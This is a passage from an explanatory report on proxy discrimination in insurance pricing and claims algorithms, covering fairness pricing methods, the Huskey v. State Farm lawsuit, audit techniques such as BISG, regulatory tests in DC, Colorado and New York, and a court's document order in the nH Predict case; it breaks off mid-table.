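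Banning individual proxies works no better here than for demand models, because other inputs carry much of the same information. In the example without the bad roads, suppose that 70 percent of group B and 30 percent of group A work in one kind of job, regardless of area. If the insurer deletes area from the model and keeps job, it charges drivers in that job $540 and other drivers $460. If it keeps both, a northern driver in that job has about a 90 percent chance of belonging to group B and pays $581, while a southern driver in another job pays $419. As the insurer adds more such inputs, its prices get closer to the $600 and $400 it would charge if it used group membership openly.

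But more data can also remove the need for a proxy. Suppose the difference between the groups comes entirely from mileage. In both groups, drivers who cover long distances cost $700 and the rest cost $300. Three quarters of group B and one quarter of group A drive long distances, which gives the original averages of $600 and $400. A model given each driver's mileage charges $700 or $300, and neither area nor group improves its predictions, so the unawareness and discrimination-free prices are the same.

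The groups would still pay very different amounts. When the model used only the area, group B paid an average of $536 and group A $464, a difference of $72. With mileage, the averages are $600 and $400, a difference of $200. The better data ended the proxy discrimination but nearly tripled the difference in average prices. A regulator that measured progress by average prices would conclude that the model had become less fair.

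Prince and Schwarcz's argument is therefore strongest where group membership predicts claims for reasons the insurer can't measure directly. This is probably common, since insurers rarely observe how people drive, and it is hard to rule out in any particular case.

### Which causes of risk may count?

Actuaries reply that prices should follow risk. The north's customers cost $560 on average, and someone has to pay for their claims. If one insurer charges $500 everywhere, a competitor can offer $460 in the south and take the customers there, who cost $440. The first insurer is left with northern customers who cost $560 and pay $500. The federal court in *Property Casualty Insurers Association of America v. Donovan*, a case about insurers and disparate impact, accepted that insurers depend on risk classification to cover their costs and stay solvent. Lindholm's team lists this kind of customer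 loss among the questions its pricing method leaves open.

That is a good reason to apply a discrimination-free rule to every insurer at once, as the UK did with its ban on price walking, but a weaker reason to have no rule. If all insurers had to charge $500, none could win the southern customers by pricing on area, though they could still compete for them through advertising or eligibility rules.

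Risk-based prices also give people information. At the workshop, the economist Benjamin Keys said they steer development away from high-risk areas. In the example, this argument supports the $50 charge for bad roads but not the other $120. A driver who avoids the north avoids some accidents, but moving to the south doesn't otherwise make anyone cheaper to insure.

Even the $50 is disputable. Suppose that group B lives mostly in the north because landlords elsewhere once refused to rent to its members. Lindholm's discrimination-free price still includes the $50, because northern roads raise every driver's claims. In their article on fairness, Lindholm's team accepts a characteristic that fully explains claims, whether its link to the protected group is causal or coincidental, and cites European Commission guidelines that allow insurers to use it. Under counterfactual fairness, the cause matters.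 If a group B driver would probably have lived in the south had they belonged to group A, group membership caused the $50 charge, and the price is unfair to that driver.

The two sides disagree about whether an insurer may charge for a real risk that past discrimination made more common in one group. Data cannot settle this question, because both sides can already agree on every expected cost and on how people came to live where they do.

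### Credit-based insurance scores

Many US insurers use a credit-based insurance score, a number designed to predict claims from how a person has borrowed and repaid money. The score is a hard case because it predicts claims but has no obvious connection to driving or to the condition of a house, and because it may be related to race.

Philip Barlow, of the insurance department in Washington, DC, told the workshop that his office had wanted to ban credit scores. It became more conflicted after it obtained insurers' claims data and found that claims matched premiums. Barlow thought insurers could explain the "statistical why" behind their models but not always the "rational why".

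Matching claims to premiums shows that a score is accurate, but not how much of its effect comes from race. Suppose customers with low scores cost an average of $650 and those with high scores $450, and that their premiums are the same as their costs. In an invented population, group B makes up 75 percent of the low scorers and 25 percent of the high scorers:

| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
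| Expected claims, group A | $425 | $575 |
| Expected claims, group B | $525 | $675 |
| Average claims and premium | $450 | $650 |
| Discrimination-free price, equal weights | $475 | $625 |

Within each group, low scorers average $150 more in claims than high scorers. The other $50 of the $200 difference in premiums is there because low scorers are more likely to belong to group B. If the groups cost the same and the score accounted for the full $200, a regulator would see the same averages and premiums. Telling the two cases apart requires claims data broken down by both score and race. Insurers often don't record race, so an auditor may have to infer it.

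The $150 also needs an explanation. People who are careful with money may also be careful drivers. Or customers who are short of cash may file claims for small losses that a richer customer would pay for, as the driver who scraped the gatepost did. Under either explanation, the score would be equally accurate and the discrimination-free price would include the $150. But under the second, the insurer would be charging people more because they can't afford to absorb small losses, even though they have no more accidents than anyone else. If past discrimination in jobs or lending had damaged some customers' credit, the dispute would be the same as the one over the northern roads.

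Barlow's data give a good reason not to dismiss the scores as arbitrary. They don't settle whether insurers should be allowed to use them.

### Trading one aim against another

Recent research treats fairness as one of several objectives and calculates how much of one must be given up to improve another. In *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026) ask how similar an insurer can make the mix of groups across its price classes before prices must move away from individual risk. The original example, with costs of $400 and $600 and no bad roads, shows the trade-off. The last column gives the average squared difference between each customer's price and expected cost.

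| Price classes | Group B's share of each class | Average squared difference from expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| $400 and $600, by group | 0% and 100% | 0 |
| $440 and $560, by area | 20% and 80% | 6,400 |
| $500 for everyone | 50% | 10,000 |

Hansen and colleagues prove that, in general, making the classes more alike beyond some threshold necessarily makes prices less accurate. They also show that two sets of classes with the same similarity score can lose very different amounts of accuracy in reaching the same average price change for each group, so the mix of groups does not fully determine the loss. The answer also depends on the population a regulator has in mind, which may differ from the insurer's current customers.

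*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* compared several ways of building a fair model. XGBoost, a machine-learning method, predicted claims more accurately than the standard regression model but made disparities between groups larger. One correction did best on group fairness, and another did best on individual and counterfactual fairness. The researchers then searched for combinations of models in which no aim could be improved without making another worse, and used a formula to select a compromise. An insurer or regulator using this approach would still have to decide how much each aim matters, because the formula needs those priorities as inputs.

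In *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, Miao and Pesenti (2026) define a price as fair if a slight shift in the protected characteristic would not change it. The insurer can use all of its data to model losses, but it sets prices using the probabilities closest to the real ones that meet this condition. With several protected characteristics, there may be no probabilities that meet it for all of them, so the paper solves for each characteristic separately and combines the results. A category such as sex can't shift slightly, so the paper approximates it with a continuous variable.

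Their method also keeps expected losses unchanged so that some customers don't subsidize others. This appears to apply to each set of permitted characteristics. If so, a price equal to expected claims would stay at $560 in the north and $440 in the south, and the method would change only prices that include an additional charge, such as one for the risk of very large losses. Someone who objects to the $120 difference itself would need the discrimination-free price or a causal rule instead.

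All of these methods concern predicted cost, and the insurer can undo their effect when it sets the final price. Huang points out that equal prices don't mean equal markups. If each member of one group costs $400 to insure, each member of another costs $500, and everyone pays $520, the insurer makes $120 on each member of the first group and $20 on each member of the second. It can keep the higher markup if the first group is less likely to shop around, and a test of the cost model alone would not show this.

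### Huskey v. State Farm

The best-known US lawsuit over proxy discrimination by an insurance algorithm concerns claims rather than prices. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued State Farm, the largest US home insurer, in December 2022, and Riian Wynn later joined the case. Schwarcz told Bloomberg Law (*AI's Racial Bias Claims Tested in Court as US Regulations Lag*, 2025) that it was the first insurance suit of its kind he knew of.

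Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) compares Wynn with a white neighbor who was also insured by State Farm. In March 2022, a storm blew the roof membrane off their connected townhouses, and both filed claims the same day. According to the complaint, State Farm asked Wynn for more documents and inspections, covered less of her damage, and took more than eight months to resolve her claim, about three months longer than the neighbor's.

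The plaintiffs also rely on a 2021 YouGov survey of 648 white and 151 Black State Farm customers in six Midwestern states. NPR Illinois (2022) credits the survey and its analysis to a center at New York University's law school that also represents the plaintiffs.

| Customers' experience | White | Black | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim paid within a month | 39% | 30% | Under 5% |
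| Asked for additional material | 46% | 64% | Under 1% |
| Three or more interactions with staff | 49% | 58% | Under 10% |

The difference in paperwork is the strongest result. The complaint also calls the difference in interactions statistically significant, but its threshold of "under 10 percent" is looser than the usual 5 percent. It is unclear whether the survey accounted for anything other than race. If the Black customers had older roofs or more complicated damage, the gaps might have appeared without any algorithm. And because the survey covers the whole claims process, it can't separate the software's effects from those of the people who handled the claims.

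### The alleged mechanism

According to the complaint, State Farm's software predicts how likely a claim is to be fraudulent or complicated. It sorts claims into "low touch" or "no touch", which the company pays almost immediately, and "high touch", which get more scrutiny. The plaintiffs allege that the software uses inputs closely related to race, or was trained on biased records, and therefore sends more claims from Black customers for extra checks.

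They also describe a feedback loop that works through the fraud labels. Suppose two groups each file 1,000 claims, of which 2 percent are fraudulent. The insurer investigates a random 300 claims from the first group and 150 from the second. If it catches every fraud it investigates, it will find about six in the first group and three in the second. If the insurer then labels every uninvestigated claim as honest, a model trained on these records will learn that the first group commits fraud twice as often, and will send even more of its claims for investigation. If the insurer trains the model only on investigated claims, the fraud rate is 2 percent for both groups. This correction works here because the insurer chose claims at random, which a real fraud model doesn't do.

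The plaintiffs have not shown that State Farm's software works this way. They base much of their account on vendors' descriptions, the company's public statements and research on other algorithms. In its motion to dismiss, State Farm (2023) argued that the plaintiffs had not identified the algorithms, explained how they were biased, or shown that the algorithms affected either woman's claim. A spokesman denied the allegations to Bloomberg Law.

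### What the court has decided

In September 2023, federal judge Virginia Kendall of the Northern District of Illinois dismissed claims under two provisions of the Fair Housing Act. She allowed a claim to continue under a third provision, which bans discrimination in services connected with the sale of a home. A disparate-impact claim needs a statistical disparity, a specific policy and a causal connection between them. Kendall found all three plausible, which was enough at that stage. She noted that the complaint did not show whether the survey controlled for other factors.

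State Farm also argued that the suit was blocked by the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which limits how far general federal laws can interfere with state insurance regulation. Kendall disagreed for now, partly because the plaintiffs were challenging how the company handled claims and were not asking the court to judge whether its practices were actuarially sound. An insurer can defend unequal premiums by pointing to unequal expected costs, but that doesn't explain why two neighbors with the same storm damage should wait different lengths of time for payment. State Farm could still argue that the extra checks catch fraud, and Kendall left it free to raise the Act again if actuarial questions become central.

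In February 2024, a magistrate judge wrote that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether the alleged tools existed, and that "State Farm did not seem entirely sure". In the order, which appears in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, the judge told both sides to identify the tools before examining their effects and left company-wide claims data for a later phase. Those data could show whether the survey's gaps persist among customers with similar damage. In January 2025, another magistrate judge granted State Farm a protective order and denied most of the plaintiffs' request for more evidence, according to the court's *Notification of Docket Entry* (2025).

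The federal government has turned against the legal theory behind the case. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and the Justice Department repealed its regulations on it, according to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026). But an executive order can't change the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the act allows disparate-impact claims, so private plaintiffs such as Huskey and Wynn can continue without the government's support.

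As of February 2026, the two sides were still gathering evidence, and the court had not decided whether the plaintiffs could represent other Black customers. No court has found that State Farm discriminated against them.

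## How do auditors test for proxy discrimination, and how reliable are the tests?

The survey behind Huskey's lawsuit could not separate the effect of race from the condition of customers' roofs. Auditors who can get prices or claims records have better methods. They can compare what groups pay after allowing for risk, or check whether an input loses some of its effect once race is added to the model. They can also try to predict race from the inputs, or request quotes for applicants who differ in a single detail. Because these tests measure different things, an insurer can pass one and fail another.

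### Comparing prices after controlling for risk

The most common test is a regression of price on group membership and a list of accepted risk factors:

price = μ + β × Group + γ × Risk factors + error

The variable Group is 1 for customers in the protected group and 0 for everyone else. The coefficient γ is the amount a risk factor adds to the price, and β is the average price difference between the groups among customers with the same risk factors. If β is zero, the insurer meets conditional demographic parity, at least on average.

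The result depends heavily on which factors the auditor accepts. In the invented city with bad roads in the north, a model that used only the area charged $610 in the north and $440 in the south, and group B paid $102 more on average. β is zero if the regulator accepts area as a risk factor, because everyone in an area pays the same price, and $102 if the regulator rejects it. The proxy effect is $72, which is the $102 difference minus the $30 that remained under the discrimination-free prices, so neither value of β measures it.

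### Adding race to see what moves

The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, used a more direct method in its 2007 study of credit-based insurance scores. An auditor runs the same regression twice, first without the protected characteristic and then with it. W is the input suspected of acting as a proxy:

outcome = μ + φ × W + γ × Risk factors + error

outcome = μ′ + φ′ × W + κ × Group + γ′ × Risk factors + error′

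The coefficient φ is the effect that the first regression attributes to W, and φ′ is the effect that remains once the model includes group membership. The coefficient κ is the difference between groups among people with the same W and risk factors. The shift, φ − φ′, is the part of W's apparent effect that came from its link to the group. The commission used claims as the outcome and concluded that the scores still predicted claims strongly after it added race, and that they had little effect as a proxy.

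Newer versions of the test often use prices as the outcome, which can change the result completely. For example, in the version of the city without bad roads, claims depend only on the driver's group, and the insurer charges $560 in the north and $440 in the south.

| Outcome | Effect of living in the north, without group | Effect with group added | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | $120 | $0 | $120 |
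| Prices | $120 | $120 | $0 |

The test finds the entire proxy effect when claims are the outcome but none of it when prices are, because the insurer's formula depends only on area and adding race explains nothing more. When prices are the outcome, a shift can appear only if the auditor's regression omits or simplifies something the insurer uses. An auditor who had the insurer's exact formula would therefore never find a shift, however much the formula relied on proxies.

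### Predicting the group and matching the quotes

An auditor can also train a model to predict group membership from the insurer's inputs. Huang and Hooker (2026) point out in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that accurate predictions show only that proxy discrimination is possible. In the invented city, area alone identifies a driver's group correctly 80 percent of the time. If the two groups had the same claims, the insurer would have nothing to gain from that information and its prices would not reflect it.

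In a matched-quote test, the auditor submits two applications that differ in one detail and compares the prices, which avoids the need for statistical controls. *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (Fabris et al., 2021) used this method, mostly through a price comparison website. It found that a driver's birthplace and sex directly affected prices, although national and international rules restricted their use. In extreme cases, a driver born in Laos could pay €1,000 more than an otherwise identical driver born in Milan. Riskier profiles also tended to receive fewer quotes.

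This is strong evidence of direct discrimination, because nothing else in the two applications can explain the difference. But an insurer that stopped using birthplace and got much the same information from the driver's address would pass the test. American insurers don't ask for race on their forms, so an auditor can't vary it. The auditor can vary the address instead, but then has to work out how much of the price difference reflects real differences in risk.

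### Guessing race from a name and an address

Every method except matched quotes requires the auditor to know which group each customer or area belongs to. When insurers have no record of race, auditors often infer it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which combines a person's surname with their address:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′), summed over all groups r′

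P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, according to the census. P(g | r) is the share of that group's whole population who live in area g. Suppose 60 percent of people with a certain surname are Black and 40 percent are white, and an area is home to one in 10,000 Black Americans and four in 10,000 white Americans. The chance that a resident with that surname is Black is 0.6 × 1 / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4), or 27 percent. If the area's two figures were swapped, the chance would be 86 percent.

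A newer version, BIFSG, also uses first names. Both versions assume that names and addresses are unrelated within each racial group, which is not quite true because relatives often share a surname and live near each other. Auditors commonly label each person with the most likely group, so everyone with that surname counts as white in the first area and Black in the second.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, measured how using proxy race affects audit results. They used the records of 1.85 million licensed drivers on North Carolina's voter rolls, which include self-reported race. They assigned each person the average monthly premium that a website listed for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same zip code. Of the people BIFSG labeled Black, 74 percent were Black, and of those it labeled white, 86 percent were white,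 but it also labeled about a third of all Black voters as white.

Mislabeling mixes the groups together. If β_k is the true average for group k, the expected average for people labeled j is

E[β̃_j] = Σ (n_k→j / ñ_j) × β_k, summed over the groups k

Here n_k→j is the number of people from group k who were labeled j, and ñ_j is the total number labeled j. Most people in the sample were white and white people had the lowest premiums, so mixing pulled the other groups' averages toward the white average. Mixing alone would have reduced the measured gap between Black and white drivers from $2.66 to $1.71 a month.

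The measured gap was larger, not smaller:

| Black–white gap per month | No controls | Controls for age and sex | Controls for age, sex, and local income, poverty and unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported race | $2.66 | $2.55 | $1.74 |
| Inferred race | $3.42 | $3.26 | $2.27 |

This is probably because the address affects both the label and the price. White people in mostly Black areas are more likely to be labeled Black, and Black people in mostly white areas to be labeled white. If premiums are higher in mostly Black areas, the people labeled Black are disproportionately those who pay the most.

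In the invented city without the bad roads, group B pays $72 more on average than group A. An auditor who labels all northerners B and all southerners A gets 80 percent of the labels right but measures a gap of $120. An auditor who gets the same share right but makes errors at random measures a gap of $43. Auditors therefore can't tell from label accuracy alone whether an audit overstates or understates a disparity.

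Xin and colleagues conclude that audits based on inferred race are useful for diagnosis but not a definitive measure of discrimination. The premiums they used were area averages for a standard driver, which probably tied price to address more closely than actual bills would. They suggest that a trusted third party could hold data on people's race and run the tests without sharing it with insurers.

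### Washington's $271 gap

The District of Columbia's insurance department, DISB, examined real premiums. DISB (2024) collected data from 23 car insurers for 2019 to 2021. The main analysis, in DISB's *Report on Market Conduct Examination*, covers policies with one driver and one car and infers race with BIFSG. It uses this regression, with white drivers as the reference group:

premium = α + β₁ × Asian or Pacific Islander + β₂ × Black + β₃ × Hispanic + controls + error

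Without controls, β₂ is the difference between the average annual premiums of Black drivers ($1,031) and white drivers ($705). Hispanic drivers paid $849 on average, and Asian and Pacific Islander drivers paid $722. When DISB controlled for the driver's age, marital status and driving record, the age of the car, coverage limits, any earlier lapse in coverage and a few other details, the gap between Black and white drivers fell from $326 to $271.

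DISB deliberately controlled for only some rating factors. It accepted those with a plausible connection to losses that a layperson could understand, and those, such as sex, that it did not expect to correlate strongly with race. It either did not collect or did not analyze credit-based insurance scores and homeowner discounts, both of which may be related to race. The remaining $271 is the combined effect of everything DISB left out. A regression that included every factor would explain the whole gap, whether or not the rating plan was fair, because the plan calculates every premium mechanically from those factors.

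Cathy O'Neil, whose firm ORCAA analyzed the data for DISB, treats the choice as a negotiation. *Navigating Risk and Fairness in P&C Insurance with Algorithmic Auditing* (Nibbelin, 2026) describes her framework, in which an insurer proposes a factor to explain a gap, the regulator decides whether the factor is legitimate, and the auditor measures the gap again. This makes the judgment visible, but two regulators with the same data can still reach opposite conclusions.

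The claims data complicate the picture. DISB could match premiums with losses for 237,595 policies from 2019 and 2020:

| Inferred race | Average premium | Average losses | Losses as a share of premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | $710 | $256 | 36% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | $735 | $280 | 38% |
| Hispanic | $859 | $370 | 43% |
| Black | $1,024 | $612 | 60% |

Black drivers paid $314 more than white drivers and cost $355 more in claims. If premiums should match costs, insurers were undercharging Black drivers as a group relative to white drivers. The insurers' trade association, NAMIC (2024), called the method flawed and said the study did not support the idea that protected groups faced unfair discrimination.

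The losses are good evidence against the $271 being an overcharge, but they don't rule out proxy discrimination. A group can pay less than its average cost even if insurers charge its careful members extra based on inputs that reveal their race. To measure this, DISB would have needed to regress claims on the insurers' actual inputs, with and without race, which it couldn't do without the credit scores.

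DISB found that Black policyholders filed more than twice as many claims as white ones, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that there is no evidence that Black and Hispanic drivers are more prone to accidents. It suggests several causes for the difference that have little to do with driving skill. Wealthier drivers can pay for small losses themselves, are more likely to park off the street, and may live near better roads. DISB had no data to test these explanations.

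Inferring race is probably less of a problem in the District than in North Carolina, because the District doesn't let insurers price by territory. An address can't raise a premium directly, which weakens the main mechanism that inflated the North Carolina gap. If errors in the inferred race labels mostly just mix the groups, the true gap is larger than $326.

### Colorado's draft and New York's letter

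DISB measured the gap without deciding how large a gap was acceptable. Colorado has gone further with Senate Bill 21-169, enacted in July 2021, which prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate against protected groups. Under the law, insurers are also responsible for testing their systems and are expected to correct any harm they find.

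In September 2023, Colorado's insurance regulator published a draft test that life insurers would run every year. An insurer would infer each applicant's race with BIFSG and run regressions of its approval decisions and premiums on race. It could control only for the type and size of the policy and the applicant's age, sex and tobacco use. A disparity would count if it was statistically significant at the 5 percent level and exceeded 5 percentage points in approval rates or 5 percent of the average premium. The insurer would then add and remove race as a variable to see which coefficients on outside data shifted. Huang and Hooker note that the draft treats any shift as a sign of possible unfair discrimination, although almost any coefficient moves a little when an auditor adds a variable.

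The life insurers' trade association, ACLI, proposed an alternative in June 2024 that would give insurers more choice of controls and methods, and would also control for the output of the insurer's own model. Controlling for that output could defeat most of the test's purpose. In the city without bad roads, drivers with the same model output all pay the same price, so the test would find no disparity even though the whole $120 difference between areas is a proxy effect. The test could still catch an insurer that added a charge after the model made its prediction.

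Colorado's test was still a draft when Huang and Hooker wrote about it in May 2026. New York issued its final guidance, Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, in July 2024. The letter covers underwriting and pricing. It encourages insurers to check for disproportionate adverse effects on protected groups but does not require a particular statistical method. Insurers needn't collect more data on protected characteristics for this purpose and may infer group membership by accepted methods. Because insurers can choose different methods, two that follow the letter in good faith could report figures that can't be compared.

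Colorado's reliance on statistical significance creates another difficulty. A small insurer may have too little data for a large disparity to reach significance. Huang and Hooker propose *equivalence testing*, a method from drug regulation. Instead of passing unless the data prove a disparity, an insurer passes only if the data show that any disparity is small enough. These invented results show the difference, with a tolerance of 5 percent:

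| Measured premium gap | Plausible range (90% confidence interval) | Colorado's draft rule | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% to 3% | Pass | Pass |
| 8% | −2% to 18% | Pass | Not enough information |
| 6% | 3% to 9% | Fail | Not enough information |
| 8% | 6% to 10% | Fail | Fail |

In the second row, the insurer passes under the draft rule because its data are poor, so it has little reason to collect better data. An equivalence test requires the insurer to gather more evidence before it can pass.

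### Thirty-four insurers in Illinois

Huang and Hooker tried their methods on quotes that the news organization ProPublica published in 2017. The quotes came from 34 Illinois car insurers and covered 923 zip codes. The address varied, but the driver was always a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry.

A zip code counted as minority if at least half of its residents were not white, which was true of 104. The average quote was $482 a year in those areas and $356 in the others, a difference of about 35 percent. Average losses per insured car, according to state data, were only 12 percent higher. For each insurer, the researchers fitted this equation:

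log(premium) = μ + β × Minority + γ × log(State risk) + ψ × Chicago + r

State risk is the area's average loss per insured car, Chicago is 1 for zip codes in the city, and r is whatever the other terms don't explain. Since the equation uses logarithms, β corresponds to a ratio between prices. A β of 0.087, the lowest of the 34, means that the insurer charged about 9 percent more in minority areas than in other areas with the same state risk. The highest β was 0.356, or 43 percent more. In dollars, the gaps ran from $34 to $158 a year.

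All 34 insurers failed the equivalence test. To pass, an insurer had to keep the gap between the two prices under 5 percent of the average premium, or $18.51, and their ratio between 0.80 and 1.25. The 5 percent limit comes from Colorado's draft, and the ratio rule from employment law. The paper's confidence intervals show that 17 would have passed on the ratio alone, so the choice of tolerance decided the result for half the insurers.

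Huang and Hooker then tested whether state risk was a proxy for race. They ran the regression with and without the minority indicator and measured the shift in γ. The shift was not statistically significant for any of the 34 insurers under the usual formula, but it was significant for all of them under the corrected formula Huang and Hooker used.

The correction concerns the *standard error*, which measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample. The usual formula assumes that prices contain random noise, but a pricing algorithm always returns the same quote for the same application, so r is the difference between the insurer's complicated formula and the auditor's simple one. The correction made the standard error of the price gap β anywhere from 31 percent smaller to 78 percent larger, but it didn't change any verdict.

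It mattered much more for the shift, which is a difference between two estimates:

Var(φ̂ − φ̂′) = Var(φ̂) + Var(φ̂′) − 2 × Cov(φ̂, φ̂′)

Var is the variance, the square of the standard error, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the two estimates vary together. According to Huang and Hooker, standard practice treats the estimates as independent and leaves out the last term. But both regressions use the same prices for the same zip codes, so a sample that raises one estimate also raises the other. Most of the uncertainty cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other, just as a bathroom scale that reads two pounds heavy still gives the right weight for a pair of shoes if someone steps on it with and without them and takes the difference.

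Suppose two estimates each have a standard error of 3. The standard error of their difference is √(9 + 9), or about 4.2, if they are independent, but √(18 − 17.82), or about 0.4, if their correlation is 0.99. The actual reductions in standard error were similar, averaging 92 percent. For Metropolitan Property and Casualty, γ shifted by 12.5 percent. That shift was 1.34 standard errors from zero under the usual formula, below the cutoff of 1.645, and 15.73 under the corrected one.

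Statistical significance shows only that a shift is unlikely to be zero, so Huang and Hooker also required the shift to exceed 10 percent of the original coefficient before they flagged an insurer. They describe this threshold as their own judgment. Sixteen insurers met both conditions.

These 34 findings add less evidence beyond the price gaps than they seem to. In a linear regression, the shift equals the gap between groups (κ) multiplied by a number that measures how closely the suspected proxy tracks group membership. That number depends on the zip codes, not the insurer, so it is practically the same for all 34. The published figures give about 0.09 both for Metropolitan, which had the largest gap, and for Garrison, which had the smallest. Any insurer with a racial price gap would therefore show a proxy shift roughly proportional to that gap.

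The 10 percent threshold flagged USAA Casualty, whose gap was $35, but not Metropolitan Group, whose gap was $120. USAA Casualty's quotes responded so weakly to state risk that even a tiny shift was a large share of the coefficient. A regulator who used the flags to decide whom to investigate first would have started with the company that had the smaller gap.

The data limit the conclusions further. Everyone at an address gets the same quote, so the study compares places rather than people, and a white teacher in a minority zip code pays the higher price too. The state risk figures are averages for all insurers from 2012 to 2014, while the quotes are from 2017. The industry objected that these averages can't stand in for each company's own estimate of risk. An insurer whose customers in one area really did cost more than average would look discriminatory. The quotes also can't show any disparity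 that arises from credit scores, because the driver always had excellent credit.

According to UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework*, Huang told a workshop that the analysis was meant to show how the correction changes an audit's results, not to draw conclusions about any insurer. Regulators could apply the same formulas to real policies and insurers' own claims data.

### Five benchmark premiums

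A single coefficient also doesn't show which customers a proxy affects. In *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates*, published by the Casualty Actuarial Society in March 2026, Côté, Côté and Charpentier calculate five benchmark premiums for each customer and compare them with one another and with the price the insurer charges.

Three of the benchmarks are the best-estimate, unawareness and discrimination-free prices from the previous section, which the toolbox calls best-estimate, unaware and aware. The other two aim at equal prices across groups. The *corrective premium* changes each customer's best estimate so that both groups end up with the same spread of prices. A driver who is more expensive than 70 percent of group A pays the same as one who is more expensive than 70 percent of group B. This requires the insurer to use group membership openly. The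 *hyperaware premium* is the average corrective premium of everyone with the same permitted characteristics:

μ_H(x) = E[μ_C(X, D) | X = x]

It gets as close to equal prices as it can without charging two otherwise identical people differently. For the 2,000 drivers in the city with bad roads, the five benchmarks are:

| Premium | Group A, south | Group A, north | Group B, south | Group B, north |
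|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate | $400 | $450 | $600 | $650 |
| Unaware | $440 | $610 | $440 | $610 |
| Aware | $500 | $550 | $500 | $550 |
| Hyperaware | $515 | $535 | $515 | $535 |
| Corrective (average) | $519 | $550 | $500 | $531 |

Under the corrective premium, each group pays $525 on average. This requires charging group B drivers $19 less than group A drivers in the same area, although group B drivers cost $200 more to insure. The hyperaware premium charges both groups the same price within an area and cuts the charge for living near the bad roads from $50 to $20. An insurer has to choose which premium to aim for before it can say whether its prices match it.

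The most useful measure for an auditor is what the paper calls *proxy vulnerability*, the unaware premium minus the aware premium. It estimates how much more or less a customer would pay because the model inferred a characteristic it was not supposed to use. In this example, it is $60 for northern drivers and −$60 for southern drivers. It is large only when the groups differ in cost and the permitted inputs reveal the group, so it avoids the false alarms of a test that only checks whether the inputs predict group membership.

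Côté and colleagues applied the toolbox to about 768,000 vehicles insured in Québec in 2016 and 2017. They treated a low credit score, rather than race, as the sensitive characteristic. If an insurer had deleted credit scores from its model, most customers would have received a small discount and a minority would have been overcharged. The worst-affected group, 1.6 percent of the portfolio, had no property insurance and less than three years' driving experience. Their median overcharge was C$70, on average claims of C$540. Elsewhere, the discount was at most C$23. Overcharges and discounts averaged close to zero across the whole portfolio, so an auditor who looked only at that average would have missed the overcharges.

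Auditors can also use the toolbox to compare the insurer's actual price with the benchmarks, which catches adjustments made after the cost model. The researchers tested a modified version of their partner insurer's prices to protect its business secrets, so the results do not show whether that insurer's real prices discriminate. If an insurer had to infer race from names and addresses, the errors that Xin and colleagues found would affect every benchmark that depends on race.

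### Passing with the wrong objective

All these tests measure differences associated with group membership, so they can't detect a harm that falls equally on every group. Suppose an insurer uses the renewal prices from the earlier example, charging $650 to customers who seldom react to a price increase and $600 to those who shop around, although each costs $500 to insure. If half of each racial group shops around, both groups pay $625 on average. The coefficient on race is zero, and adding race to the regression doesn't change the other coefficients. Matched quotes for a Black customer and a white customer with the same habits are identical.

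The insurer passes all these tests, even though half its customers pay $50 more than others with the same risk. The toolbox would show that some people's prices are further above cost than others', but not why. A health insurer that stopped paying for every patient's nursing care on day 17 could pass too, as long as each group lost the same number of needed days. An auditor would have to know what the system was maximizing in order to find either problem.

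## How can outsiders find out what an insurer's system optimizes?

To learn what an insurer's system optimizes, an outsider has to find out the label in its training data, the threshold at which a score changes a decision, the business measure that managers want to improve, and the targets that staff have to meet. For nH Predict, the label appears to be days spent in a nursing home. The business measure may have included the savings that naviHealth shared with insurers, and the staff target was reportedly to keep stays within 1 percent of the forecast length.

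Outcomes such as denial rates aren't enough to determine what an insurer's system optimizes. Two insurers could each deny 14 percent of requests, one because its doctors apply strict criteria and the other because a manager chose a savings figure and worked backward to the denial rate needed to reach it.

### Filings, researchers and insiders

A US rate filing usually makes the label easy to identify, because the insurer has to support its prices with claims data. The filing also lists the factors that determine each customer's premium. But the insurer doesn't normally have to explain why it chose one defensible discount over another, so a retention target can remain hidden. Allstate's Maryland filing revealed more only because regulators asked for it. Some states also let insurers keep the models behind their rates confidential, and rate filings don't cover how a company pays its claims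 staff.

Researchers can learn more about the label than anyone else outside the company. Obermeyer's team replaced the label in its own models and measured what changed. But the data came from a hospital that used the algorithm, and insurers rarely have to give researchers anything. Those that cooperate can set conditions, and Côté and colleagues had to test an altered version of their partner's prices. A company that expects an embarrassing result can decline, so the published studies probably aren't a fair sample.

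Information about thresholds and staff targets has mostly come from insiders. Employees and internal documents were the sources for reports on naviHealth's 1 percent goal, EviCore's dial and the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each claim. A case manager knows her own target but may never have seen the contract that explains it, and the company can reply that her account is partial or out of date. Confidentiality agreements discourage others from talking. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects employees who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. This protection does not extend to employees who tell a reporter, or who report a target they think is legal but harmful.

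### The document order in the UnitedHealth case

A court can make a company answer. On March 9, 2026, Elkins, the magistrate judge in the lawsuit over nH Predict, ruled on seven categories of documents and information that the plaintiffs had requested. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) granted at least part of every category:

| Category | What UnitedHealth must provide | What it can keep back |
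|---|---|---|
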